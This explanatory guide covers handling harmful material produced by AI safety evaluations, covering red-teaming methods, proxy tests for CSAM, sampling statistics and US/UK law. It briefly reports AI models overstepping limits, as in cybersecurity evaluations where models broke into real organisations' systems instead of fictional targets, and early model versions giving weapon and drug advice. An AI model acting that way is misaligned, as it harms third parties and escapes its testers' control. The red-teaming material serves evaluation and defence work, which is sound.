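# Handling the Harmful Material Produced by AI Safety Evaluations

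## What harmful test artifacts are and why they need handling

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can or will do something harmful. Developers run these tests before they release a model and after they change it. Government institutes, universities and hired specialists also run them. In a benchmark, testers give every model the same list of prompts (the requests that a user types, speaks or uploads) in the same way, so that they can compare the scores. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries who try to make the model produce harmful output, and they change their approach as they learn what works. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red teaming from military war-gaming, where one team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, through simulated break-ins in cybersecurity to AI testing.

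Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into four stages in which testers plan it, attack the model, analyse the outputs and act on the findings. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harm being tested for. Each successful attack also creates a harmful text or image, and somebody has to decide who may look at it, where to keep it and when to destroy it.

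### What one attempt leaves behind

An artifact is anything a test leaves behind, and a single attempt produces several. The tester writes a prompt and the model returns an output. If the exchange continues, the turns form a transcript. When the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, the transcript also includes every command and result. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, then gives the output a label that records whether it is violating (breaks the law or the rules the test checks) and how serious it is. A reviewer, who is always a person, may later open the artifacts to label, check or investigate them. The testing software records most of this in a log as the test runs.

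*Log Files*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing tool Inspect, describes what the tool keeps by default. Every run writes a log with the input, output and score of each attempt, including any images. For several large model providers, the log also records an identifying number for each request, so that a tester can point the provider to it. When a tester retries a failed run, Inspect writes a new log and keeps the old one. It also keeps the old score in the history if a reviewer corrects it.

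Researchers need all of this to check their results. A tester who deletes one file after a bad output has probably not deleted the output, because the same text may also be in an earlier log, a backup, a colleague's screenshot or the provider's records.

The volume of test output makes the copies harder to find. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* tested nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, running each model on each task ten times. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. If half reach that length, the set contains over 30 million words, and a harmful passage could be anywhere in it. Some tests also leave models behind. The artifacts of *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous knowledge that persists inside safety-trained models, include checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from training that taught models to comply with harmful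 requests.

### Three families of material

Prohibited images are the family with the strictest rules. The main example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means sexual images of children and, under many laws, includes AI-generated images. Depending on the country, this family may also include sexual images of identifiable adults who did not consent.

Dangerous instructions are technical answers that could help someone hurt people, such as directions for making weapons or drugs or for breaking into computer systems. Anthropic listed real cases in the 2025 system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) for its model Claude Opus 4. When given instructions that invited misbehaviour, early versions gave detailed advice on producing methamphetamine, building improvised explosives and attacking infrastructure. The list does not include the advice itself.

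Abusive text covers hate speech, threats, harassment and violent or sexual writing. It is usually the least hazardous kind of artifact to store and, in many tests, the most common. Prompts can be abusive as well as outputs, since a tester who wants to draw out racist abuse often has to write some.

### Five ways an artifact can do harm

"Harmful" covers five different things here, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

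A test artifact can be illegal to possess, even if it is stored securely. Ofcom notes that UK law makes it a crime to possess, show, distribute or make CSAM, and its paper describes no general exception for safety testing. A team needs to write a legal procedure before testing because, as the Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) points out, testing can produce reportable content that nobody was looking for.

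A test artifact can be dangerous if someone copies it. A correct recipe for a toxic gas, for example, can cause harm if it leaves restricted storage and reaches a person who would use it. Keeping the number of copies and readers small guards against this, but it has to be done early because nobody can take back what a reader has learned.

Harmful test material can distress the reviewers authorised to see it. Secure storage doesn't protect them, but reducing how much they view helps. Ofcom describes a platform on which the social media company Snap and the security firm HackerOne blurred harmful images until the red teamer chose to reveal them. The same paper reports Anthropic's warning that its attack prompts can cause offence and anxiety even without the model's answers.

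An artifact can do damage if a developer trains a model on it. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from experiments in which a model received a fictional story about its own training. The transcripts ended up in the training data of Claude Opus 4, without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version then began to repeat parts of the story as fact, including a chicken company that had supposedly taken part in its training. Further training removed most, but not all, of this behaviour, and Anthropic thought a wider effect on the model very unlikely. The lasting harm was that Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to those experiments for that model. It has since added canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. These are unique markers that let developers filter a document out of training data or detect that a model has trained on it.

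Finally, an artifact can expose a real person. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) mentions tests of GPT-4o's speech functions in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. Such a recording contains a convincing copy of a person's voice, so it needs safeguards even though it contains no abuse or dangerous knowledge. The safeguard is to remove or replace whatever identifies the person, or to limit access to people who need the file.

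Most troublesome artifacts do harm in more than one of these ways. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Artifact | Harms | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image that appears to show a child | Illegal to possess; distressing to see; exposes a real child if the face is real | Legal procedure; no viewing beyond what that procedure requires; strict confidentiality |
| Working instructions for a toxic gas | Dangerous if copied; damaging in training data | A few named readers; storage apart from training data, with a canary string |
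| Violent threat that names a living journalist | Distressing to see; exposes a real person | Warning and limited viewing for the reviewer; a substitute for the name |
| Agent transcript with a customer's real password | Exposes a real person; dangerous if copied | Notice to the owner, who changes the password; removal of the password from every copy |

Safeguards address different risks, so one cannot replace another. Blurring an illegal image makes it less distressing to review, but possessing it is still illegal. A canary string keeps a document out of training data only if developers check for it, and it doesn't stop a person from copying a recipe. Marking everything "sensitive" and locking it in one folder largely prevents copying but does little about the other risks.

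### An invented evaluation

The following invented case serves as a running example. A company tests a model that writes text and makes images. Its testers make 20,000 attempts, and the graders flag 1,000 outputs. Of these, 900 are abusive texts, 80 are technical answers that might help someone cause serious harm, and 20 are sexual images. Two of the 20 images appear to show a child.

Ofcom also used a fictional example, in which a social media company sends 10,000 prompts about eating disorders to a chatbot. The regulator estimated that the exercise would take 143 person-days of staff time, from assembling the team to drafting the report. The estimate lists no time for storing, reporting or deleting the material produced, which illustrates how easily planners overlook that work.

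The figure of 1,000 flags is uncertain because the count depends on the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated graders over identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from one model, the share judged harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader. Over 20,000 attempts, those rates would give between 380 and 1,540 flags. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of harm, since some graders count any answer that is not a refusal and others count only output that could plausibly hurt someone. Part of it comes from grader error. Most of the responses flagged in the 7.7% result were refusals to help with a bomb or another weapon.

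Graders also miss harmful outputs, which is a bigger problem for handling. Across two models, the grader with the highest figure missed 35 of the 48 outputs that a human annotator had labelled as harmful. Only one person labelled the outputs, so another might have labelled them differently. Even so, the company in the example cannot assume that its other 19,000 outputs are harmless and leave them in an open folder.

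The 5% rate also does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter such material. The Tech Coalition notes that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million, and it distinguishes outputs that testers provoke from those that users encounter. How material should be handled depends more on its kind than on its rate. The two images that appear to show a child account for only one in 10,000 attempts, but they bring legal duties that the 900 abusive texts mostly do not.

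### The conflict between evidence and safety

Artifacts are the evidence that a flaw existed and that somebody fixed it. If the company deletes its 80 technical answers and the prompts behind them, it can no longer back up the number in its report. It can't show an auditor what the model wrote or test the repaired model with the same prompts. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes staff routinely turning the data from a red-teaming campaign into automated tests that they can repeat on later models. A team that discovers a fault in its grader also needs the original outputs to correct the score.

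Old transcripts can also hold things that nobody knew to look for. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models that were supposed to attack fictional targets had broken into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in stored transcripts that the first search had missed. If it had deleted every transcript after three months, it might never have found that incident.

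The same episode is also a reason to keep less of this material. Some of the runs had taken real credentials and reached a database of real customer or business data, and Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations concerned. Anyone who stole such an archive would have a guide to the victims. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a more general version of the problem, warning that its collection of attacks, which could help developers build safer systems, could also be used to train a more harmful model.

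A common compromise is to keep the harmful material and publish only aggregate results. *DANGERLENS* does this, retaining full harmful outputs as controlled research artifacts and recommending access controls, logging and retention procedures for them. This lowers the risk that the material spreads, but outsiders have to take the published results on trust. It also doesn't solve the problem of material that is illegal to hold.

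The balance also differs between the families. The 900 abusive texts are useful as evidence largely for their labels and counts, so a team could keep a sample and lose little. The 80 technical answers are harder, because an expert has to read the wording to judge whether the instructions would work. The law leaves the company little choice about the two images of an apparent child.

Convenience can also influence whether a team keeps or deletes harmful test material. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* notes that most organisations that red team have strong incentives not to share their findings. A team that deletes material early for safety also deletes evidence of its own product's faults, which is a good reason to set the deletion rule before anyone knows the results.

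### The order of tasks

Choices at each stage limit what remains possible later, so the work has a natural order.

1. Plan the test so that it creates no more harmful material than the question requires. Where the law rules out the real thing, testers can use a proxy test, in which lawful or harmless content serves to estimate how the model would behave with prohibited content.
2. Settle what happens if an illegal image appears, before anyone sends the first prompt. In the United States, companies report CSAM through the CyberTipline, a channel that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs.
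3. Judge how hazardous the technical answers are, and decide who may read them.
4. Give each artifact a handling class, a label that fixes who may see it, where it is stored and when it is deleted. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, lets staff recognise copies without opening them.
5. Review and label the outputs with as little viewing as the decision allows.
6. Protect the people who do the work, from before their first session until after their last. Besides distress, the risks include moral injury: lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values.
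7. Decide what to share with other companies, researchers and authorities, and what to publish.
8. Delete each artifact when its retention period ends, or justify keeping it again. A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve material for a court case or investigation, suspends the deletion.

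## Planning a test so that it creates less harmful material

The decisions a team makes before it sends the first prompt largely determine how much harmful material a test produces. In Ofcom's hypothetical eating-disorder exercise, assembling the team, setting the scope and developing scenarios take 43 of the 143 person-days. Ofcom distinguishes open-ended tests, which look for any unexpected risk, from targeted tests of a particular harm. Targeted tests are easier to keep small, because the team can say in advance what would count as an answer.

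How much harmful material a test needs to create depends heavily on the exact question it is meant to answer. If the company in the running example wants to know whether its model refuses requests for weapon instructions, the first few sentences of each answer may be enough. If it wants to know whether the instructions would work, an expert needs the whole answer. If it wants to know whether a filter catches abusive text, it can run the filter on abusive text it already holds and generate nothing new.

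Some harmful material should not be generated even once. For example, trying to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States and the United Kingdom, so testers there have to use a proxy.

### The child-wearing-glasses study

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed proxy test so far. It examines whether removing pictures of children from training data would stop people from using an image model to make CSAM. Child-safety organisations recommend this filtering for any training dataset that also contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. The researchers measured how easily a model trained on filtered data could draw a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual conduct because, like nudity, they can affect whether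 a viewer recognises the person as a child.

The researchers used two public datasets of captioned web images. CC3M has 2.3 million images with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million images of faces with much messier captions. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding images of children. The one they chose found 93.9% of these images in a labelled sample of CC3M and 87.3% in a sample of LAION-Face. It removed over a quarter of each dataset, including many pictures without children, but still left an estimated 9,800 images of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. The researchers then trained one model on each full dataset and one on each filtered dataset, keeping everything else the same.

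The researchers attacked the filtered models in four ways. They wrote 900 prompts from templates, used a language model to improve prompts automatically, and trained the filtered models further on 1,000 pictures of children. They also used public photographs of three child actors to personalise models, which means training a model to reproduce one particular person.

The researchers recruited 1,135 adults online to judge the results. Each adult saw 12 images and rated how confident they were that each one showed a child wearing glasses. At least three people rated every image. Five members of the research group rated the pictures of the child actors, because the researchers thought it unethical to send images of identifiable children to outsiders without the children's consent.

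The main measure was the number of attempts an attacker needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With the template prompts, the attacker needed 12 attempts on the filtered CC3M model and 9 on the filtered LAION-Face model. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt. Automatically improved prompts cut these numbers to 9 and 7. After the models were further trained on child images, the attacker needed only one more attempt on the filtered CC3M model than on the unfiltered one, and no more on the filtered LAION-Face model than on its unfiltered version. Filtering made no significant difference to personalised models.

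Filtering raised the average apparent age of the children in the pictures from about seven and a half to about 15, although further training reversed more than half of that increase. Filtering also made the LAION-Face model worse at drawing playgrounds.

A better filter might not have helped much. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect one by testing an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Prompts alone never produced the character. After further training on 200 pictures, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection when developers keep a model's weights (its learned numbers) private, and none when anyone can download and retrain the model.

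### What the proxy can and cannot show

The study is strong evidence that the filter did not remove the model's ability to draw children, because the model still drew them within a dozen attempts. What the children were wearing does not affect this conclusion.

The glasses test is much weaker evidence about CSAM itself. The 22% is a success rate for glasses, and nobody knows how to convert it into a rate for abuse images. Most of the pictures showed faces, so the test didn't cover body poses or images without a face. The researchers also don't know what offenders would accept as a usable image. A request for glasses doesn't set off safeguards that look for sexual content, so the test measures what the underlying model can draw, but not how well a finished product's other defences work.

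A good score would therefore have been weaker evidence than the bad one was. Creţu and colleagues make a similar point about their measure, saying that needing only a handful of attempts shows that a defence is inadequate, but needing many doesn't show that it is adequate, because offenders can be patient and can share computing costs.

### The argument from combination

Ofcom describes another indirect test, which the child-safety technology organisation Thorn suggested. Testers check separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. If it can do both, they infer that it could produce CSAM.

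The inference rests on image models' ability to combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen penguins and violins can usually draw a penguin playing a violin, even if no training picture contained both. The US definition of CSAM also has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Removing known CSAM from the training data is therefore not enough, because the model may still combine the two parts into a prohibited image. This is why Creţu and colleagues filtered all images of children out of the training data.

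Combination can fail, though, as it did in one case in their own study. When they gave the cartoon character a scrambled name and retrained only the part of the model that draws, the model could put the character in a forest but could not reliably give it glasses. Also retraining the part that reads the prompt raised the success rate to 85%. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models needed a critical number of training examples before they could combine concepts. It lists whether developers can block chosen combinations as an open problem.

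Two positive results therefore make the capability likely without proving it, and they don't provide a rate. It still seems right to treat such a model as capable, since the test that would settle this is illegal. The two halves of the test need separate prompts and separate sessions. The sexual half must show only unmistakable adults, and one clear image is enough for a positive result.

### Testing without producing an output

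Testers can evaluate some image models without generating a picture. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, studied LoRAs, which are small add-on files that specialise an image model in a subject or style. They fed many samples of random noise into a model with the add-on attached and averaged the activity of its internal layers, without writing a prompt or turning the result into an image. A simple classifier, trained on add-ons of known type, then used these averages to predict what a new add-on specialised in.

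The classifier recognised every CSAM add-on in the study, with 18, 34 and 74 of them for three different base models. Organisations with legal authority held these files, and the researchers never handled the abuse images used to train them. The classifier rarely raised false alarms, though for the newest base model it wrongly flagged about 4% of the add-ons trained on harmless pictures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, points out that such methods would also spare investigators from having to look at outputs, as they do now.

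The method detects only add-ons that someone trained directly on prohibited material. It doesn't cover abilities that appear when a user combines several add-ons or merges models. Few teams have lawful access to the examples that the classifier needs.

### Generating, saving and reading less

When a test does need real outputs, a team can have the software stop each one early, either at a set length, say 100 words, or once a grader sees that the model is complying. If the company had done this, it would have held only the beginning of each of its 80 technical answers, which would have been of little use to a thief.

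Answers cut off after a few words would also have been of little use to the expert. An opening can mislead, because some attacks tell the model to begin by agreeing, and the text after "Certainly" may be a refusal or nonsense. According to Ofcom, the security firm ActiveFence scores answers on a five-point scale that separates refusals from irrelevant replies and from cases where the model didn't recognise the danger. A few words are often not enough to tell these apart. A reasonable compromise is to cap the length of every answer, then let the expert request a few in full under tighter restrictions.

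A team can go further by saving a score instead of the output. It keeps the label, the prompt's reference number and the model's version and settings, and discards the text. It then can't go back and correct the grader's mistakes, which is a serious loss when graders disagree as widely as Wan and colleagues found. Keeping a random sample of outputs, including some that the grader passed as harmless, lets the team check the grader's accuracy. With image models, the prompt, the starting noise and the model together determine the picture, so a record with all three can recreate the image that the team meant to discard. A team can't use this method to dispose of an apparent CSAM image, because such an image brings reporting duties.

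Automated attacks and grading reduce how much people have to read, but they can greatly increase how much the model produces. In the glasses study, one run of the automated attack tried 40 prompts, made five images with each and returned a single image. The other 199 images hardly matter in a test about glasses, but they would all need handling if the test were about graphic violence. An automated attack therefore needs a cap on total outputs as well as on reported successes.

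Automation also misses some attacks and harmful outputs. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned news captions into unsafe prompts for five image models. Automated moderation let through a substantial amount of the harmful output. The Tech Coalition considers automated testing better for breadth and manual testing better for discovering new attacks. Kale and colleagues argue that image models still need human red teamers because unusual prompts defeat the models' safeguards so easily.

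Reusing existing artifacts creates the least new harmful material. It suits tests of filters and graders, which need harmful examples but not new ones. However, old outputs only show how older models failed, and Kale and colleagues warn that fixed tests quickly go out of date as offenders change their methods.

### How many attempts are enough

If a team makes n independent attempts, each with failure rate r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^n. When the team sees none, the 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small.

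| Attempts, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The same calculation applies to a detector. Suriyakumar and colleagues' classifier missed none of 18 add-ons for one base model, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

The bound holds only if the attempts are independent, and 300 rewordings of one prompt are not. It covers only the kinds of attack that the team tried. It also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 13 of every 48, like the weak grader described earlier, 300 attempts with no detected failures bound the true rate at about 3.7%. Even with a perfect grader, one failure in 300 attempts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A team that leaves out a failure, or stops early because the results look good, can't use the 3/n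 rule.

When failures are common, further attempts soon add little except more harmful material. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar et al., 2026) tested seven leading models on child-safety risks in text and found failure rates from 2% to 58%. If attempts were independent, a tester would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure within four attempts at the 58% rate, and within 149 at the 2% rate.

Measuring a rate takes more attempts than finding one failure, but each further attempt still adds less precision than the last. The company in the running example got 900 abusive texts from 20,000 attempts, a rate of 4.5% with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If it had stopped at the hundredth abusive text, after roughly 2,200 attempts, the margin would have been about 0.9 points. The other 800 texts reduced the margin by 0.6 points, far less than the disagreement between graders.

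Rare failures need larger tests. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a test of 2,200 attempts has only about a 20% chance of showing at least one failure. Yet a product that handles 10 million such requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. If the failure could help someone build a weapon, 30,000 attempts are easy to justify, and they would produce only about three dangerous answers. Low rates also matter because an attacker can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding. For CSAM, the same reasoning supports running more proxy tests, because the direct test is unlawful however severe the harm.

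A team can also use a small trial to decide how many outputs to generate. Creţu and colleagues had three people label a first batch of images, then used simulations to estimate how many the full study would need. The estimate was 100 images for most of the prompting experiments and 900 for one. They limited the number even though the images were harmless.

### What the written plan should contain

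Ofcom's paper lists ten good practices, several of which belong in any plan: defining the harm with examples, setting a threshold above which the model counts as unsafe, giving the team suitable support, repeating the test after major changes, reserving time for repairs and keeping open the option of cancelling the release. To define the harm in its exercise with HackerOne, Snap gave the testers about a hundred descriptions of prohibited images to try for, based on its own rules. The Tech Coalition adds that child-safety and legal experts should help decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a proxy.

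None of Ofcom's ten practices covers when to stop a test or what material to save, so a team has to add rules for both. The company's plan might look like this.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Question and decision | How often does the model produce each harm, and should the release go ahead? |
| Definitions | Written rules for each harm, with examples on both sides of the line |
| Least harmful evidence | Abuse: full text. Technical answers: 100 words, with up to ten in full for the expert. Sexual images: separate tests of adult nudity and of clothed children |
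| Number of attempts | Abuse: up to 3,000. Technical answers: 30,000, because rare failures matter |
| Normal stopping point | 100 abusive texts, 20 technical answers or one clear sexual image of an adult |
| Emergency stop | Any image that appears to show a child sexually: testing ends and the legal procedure begins |
| What to save | Every label and setting; a random sample of abusive and harmless texts; technical answers under restricted access |
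| People | Named testers who have agreed to see this material, a legal contact and a limit on reviewing hours |
| Threshold and follow-up | The failure rate that blocks release, who makes the repairs and when the team tests again |

The limit on reviewing hours should be a specific number. One expert told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing. At two minutes each, reviewing the original 1,000 flagged outputs would have taken 33 hours, too much for one person by that standard.

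The plan should also name someone who can approve changes, because testers will find things nobody expected. If testers raise a limit partway through, they should record when and why, so that readers can tell whether they planned the sample or kept searching until they found something.

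## Sexual images of children: what the law allows and what to do when one appears

The company plans to stop the test as soon as an image appears to show a child sexually. What the company may lawfully do next depends on the country, the kind of organisation it is, and above all whether anyone was trying to make the image, because US and UK law treat an accident very differently from an attempt. Neither country has a general exception for safety testing, although the UK has begun to create one.

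### The US offences

Two sections of the federal criminal code matter most. The first, Title 18, § 2252A of the U.S. Code, covers "child pornography", the statutory term for CSAM. A neighbouring section defines the term to include computer-generated images that a viewer couldn't tell from real ones, and images altered to show an identifiable child. Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly transport, receive, distribute, sell or possess such an image, or to access one with intent to view it. Receiving or distributing carries five to 20 years in prison for a first offence. Possession carries up to ten years, or up to 20 if the child is under 12. The section has no exemption for research or testing.

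The law does have a defence for some synthetic images. A defendant can escape most of the charges by proving that nobody used a real child to produce the picture. The defence isn't available for altered images of an identifiable child, and it is unclear how it applies to images from a model trained on photographs of real children.

The second statute, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, or section 1466A, closes much of that gap. It applies to visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and computer-generated pictures, and prosecutors don't have to show that the child exists. The image must either be obscene, or show certain graphic acts and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Producing, receiving, distributing or possessing such an image is an offence, and the sentences match those for CSAM. A tester could argue that an image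 made to test a model has scientific value, but only in court, after being charged.

Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies. A red teamer who asks a model for such an image may therefore have committed an offence even if the model refuses, so choosing a model that is likely to refuse doesn't remove the legal risk. A written plan that colleagues agreed to could become evidence of a conspiracy.

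Both sections offer a narrow defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images. The person must, promptly and in good faith, either take reasonable steps to destroy each image or report the matter to a law enforcement agency and give it access to the images. They may not keep the images or let anyone else see them. The company's two images fall under the limit, but the defence applies only to a charge of possession. A tester who deliberately prompted a model over the internet could face a charge of receiving or producing the image, which carries a five-year minimum and has no such defence. The wording also leaves unclear whether a copy in a log or a backup counts as another image.

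A team that finds an image by accident relies mostly on the word "knowingly" in the law for its defence. If the testers asked for adults and the model drew a child, they didn't knowingly produce CSAM. But once a reviewer has recognised the image, anything the team does with it is done knowingly, so its actions in the first hour matter a great deal.

One court has narrowed section 1466A. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using an image model to make obscene pictures of children who don't exist. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the production and distribution charges stand, and the government appealed. A lawyer who wants to cite the ruling has to check what happened on appeal. Even if it stands, the ruling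 is of little help to testers, because it concerns possession in a person's home rather than on a company's servers and leaves production a crime.

### The case for a safe harbour

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) cites Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who studies AI-generated CSAM. She says that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, and that the people testing them work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits. The glasses study shows what testers lose under this restriction, since its proxy couldn't provide a failure rate for abuse images.

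Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, meaning a law that protects testers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. Failing that, the Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute them. The department set a precedent in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal anti-hacking law.

A letter from prosecutors would be quicker to obtain than a statute but would protect testers less. A later administration could withdraw it, and it wouldn't bind state prosecutors. It also wouldn't stop a lawsuit by a child whose face appeared in a test image, because Section 2252A lets anyone harmed by the conduct sue for damages. The department could make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work on a large scale.

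The main objection is that offenders could pose as safety workers and use the safe harbour to make CSAM. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would exclude people who merely claim to be red teamers, but an offender could still get the job or set up a company, so the safe harbour would also need background checks, logging and rules for disposing of the images. The limit would also exclude independent academics unless a company hired them. She also reports political resistance from people in Washington who think big technology companies deserve punishment and see any such protection as a favour to them.

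Arkansas is one of several states whose laws on possessing CSAM include an exception for adversarial testing. The state exception gives no protection from the stricter federal law, so a company in Arkansas that relied on it alone could still face a federal charge.

Recent bills in Congress mostly cover storing or searching for existing CSAM, rather than generating new images. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. It passed the Senate in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would limit the liability of developers who screen their training data for CSAM.

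A third bill could make the testers' position harder. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), introduced in June, would require companies to assess the risks to children before offering them a chatbot, and again before any major update. It would also forbid a company to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that depicts CSAM. The paragraph creating the assessment duty does not exempt companies from the criminal law, so a company would have to assess whether its chatbot could produce these images without being legally free to try generating them.

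### How organisations read the law

Organisations have drawn different conclusions about how much testing the law allows. Thorn would do more red teaming if the law were clearer. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that there is "so much uncertainty" about which parts of the work are legally risky. Thorn relies on partners legally authorised to store and review CSAM. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers can't look at the failures and have to wait for the partners to describe them, which slows every round of improvement.

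Anthropic, by contrast, told Mithani that its in-house experts do red team for child sexual exploitation material and continue to assess what its models can do. It did not describe the method, so this testing could involve written material, proxies or both. Meta, Microsoft and the image-model sharing site Civitai have committed to Thorn's child-safety principles, which include red teaming. Few companies describe this work publicly, and Mithani suggests that fear of legal consequences may be one reason.

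The Tech Coalition advises companies to test with lawful content and scenarios, and asks lawmakers to allow well-defined safety testing. The apparent disagreement may come partly from the difference between pictures and text. The two federal sections concern visual depictions, so testing what a model writes about abuse carries less risk under them than testing the images it generates. Text can still be unlawful under other obscenity laws.

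It seems sensible to treat any prompt that deliberately seeks a sexual image of a child as off limits in the United States, even if a company's lawyers think they could defend it. Borderline prompts, such as those that ask for a young-looking adult, should require a lawyer's approval before the test, because a generated person has no real age that anyone could check afterward.

### The UK's power to authorise testers

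In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution" if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government addressed this in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026.

Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that provide a defence for people the minister has authorised to test technology. The testing must aim to find out whether the technology was built or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The section extends to activities carried out "in connection with" a test, so regulations could cover storing and reviewing the outputs as well as generating them.

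The section grants a power to create a defence but does not itself provide one. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* also describes it as a delegated power. Before a UK team starts a direct test, it therefore needs regulations that are in force and an authorisation that covers the team. If either is missing, making the image is still a crime, as it was before the Act.

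Authorisations can come with conditions, and the minister can change, suspend or withdraw them if the regulations allow it. The regulations may also require fees and make breaking a condition a crime punishable with a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, as possible testers. Ministers planned an expert group to design safeguards. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) lists the group's tasks as protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting the researchers' wellbeing.

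Section 112 lists the offences for which the minister can create a defence, and it goes well beyond CSAM:

- For children, it includes making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs or realistic computer-made images, possessing prohibited drawings, and possessing manuals on abuse.
- For adults, it includes sharing intimate images, and creating or requesting fake ones.
- It also includes extreme pornography, pornographic images of strangulation, obscene publications and indecent messages sent over public networks.

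A team that wants to know whether a model will undress a real adult in a photograph therefore has a legal problem in England. In the invented evaluation, the other 18 sexual images could raise the same problem if the testers had asked for images of a named person. The list leaves out the Act's new offence of possessing pornographic images of sexual activity with a child under 16, although that offence has a separate defence for people with a legitimate reason. Ministers can add to the list.

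Another new offence in the Act, not yet in force in August 2026, will prohibit making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A researcher who keeps a specialised add-on file like those in *Evaluation without Generation* could commit this offence without generating any images. There is a defence for work done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the defendant has to prove it. Directors and managers who consent to the offence are also liable.

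The British approach seems better than an exemption based on employment, because someone checks the tester before any image exists. The government can also make secure storage and staff support conditions of permission. But this approach delays testing and probably limits it to a few testers. A university group might wait months for approval while the model it wants to test goes out of date.

Section 184b of the German criminal code lets people hold the material or pass it on if they do so solely to carry out state tasks, tasks agreed with a public authority, or official or professional duties. They don't need a minister's approval in advance. The exemption doesn't cover making the material, and its wording leaves open whether an AI company's own safety test counts as a professional duty.

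### The US duty to report and preserve

When an image appears in a US company's test, the reporting law applies alongside the criminal law. Section 2258A, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires a provider to report to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" once it actually knows of an apparent child-pornography offence. The company doesn't have to prove the offence first. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $600,000 for a first failure, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. For later failures, these maximums rise to $850,000 and $1 million respectively.

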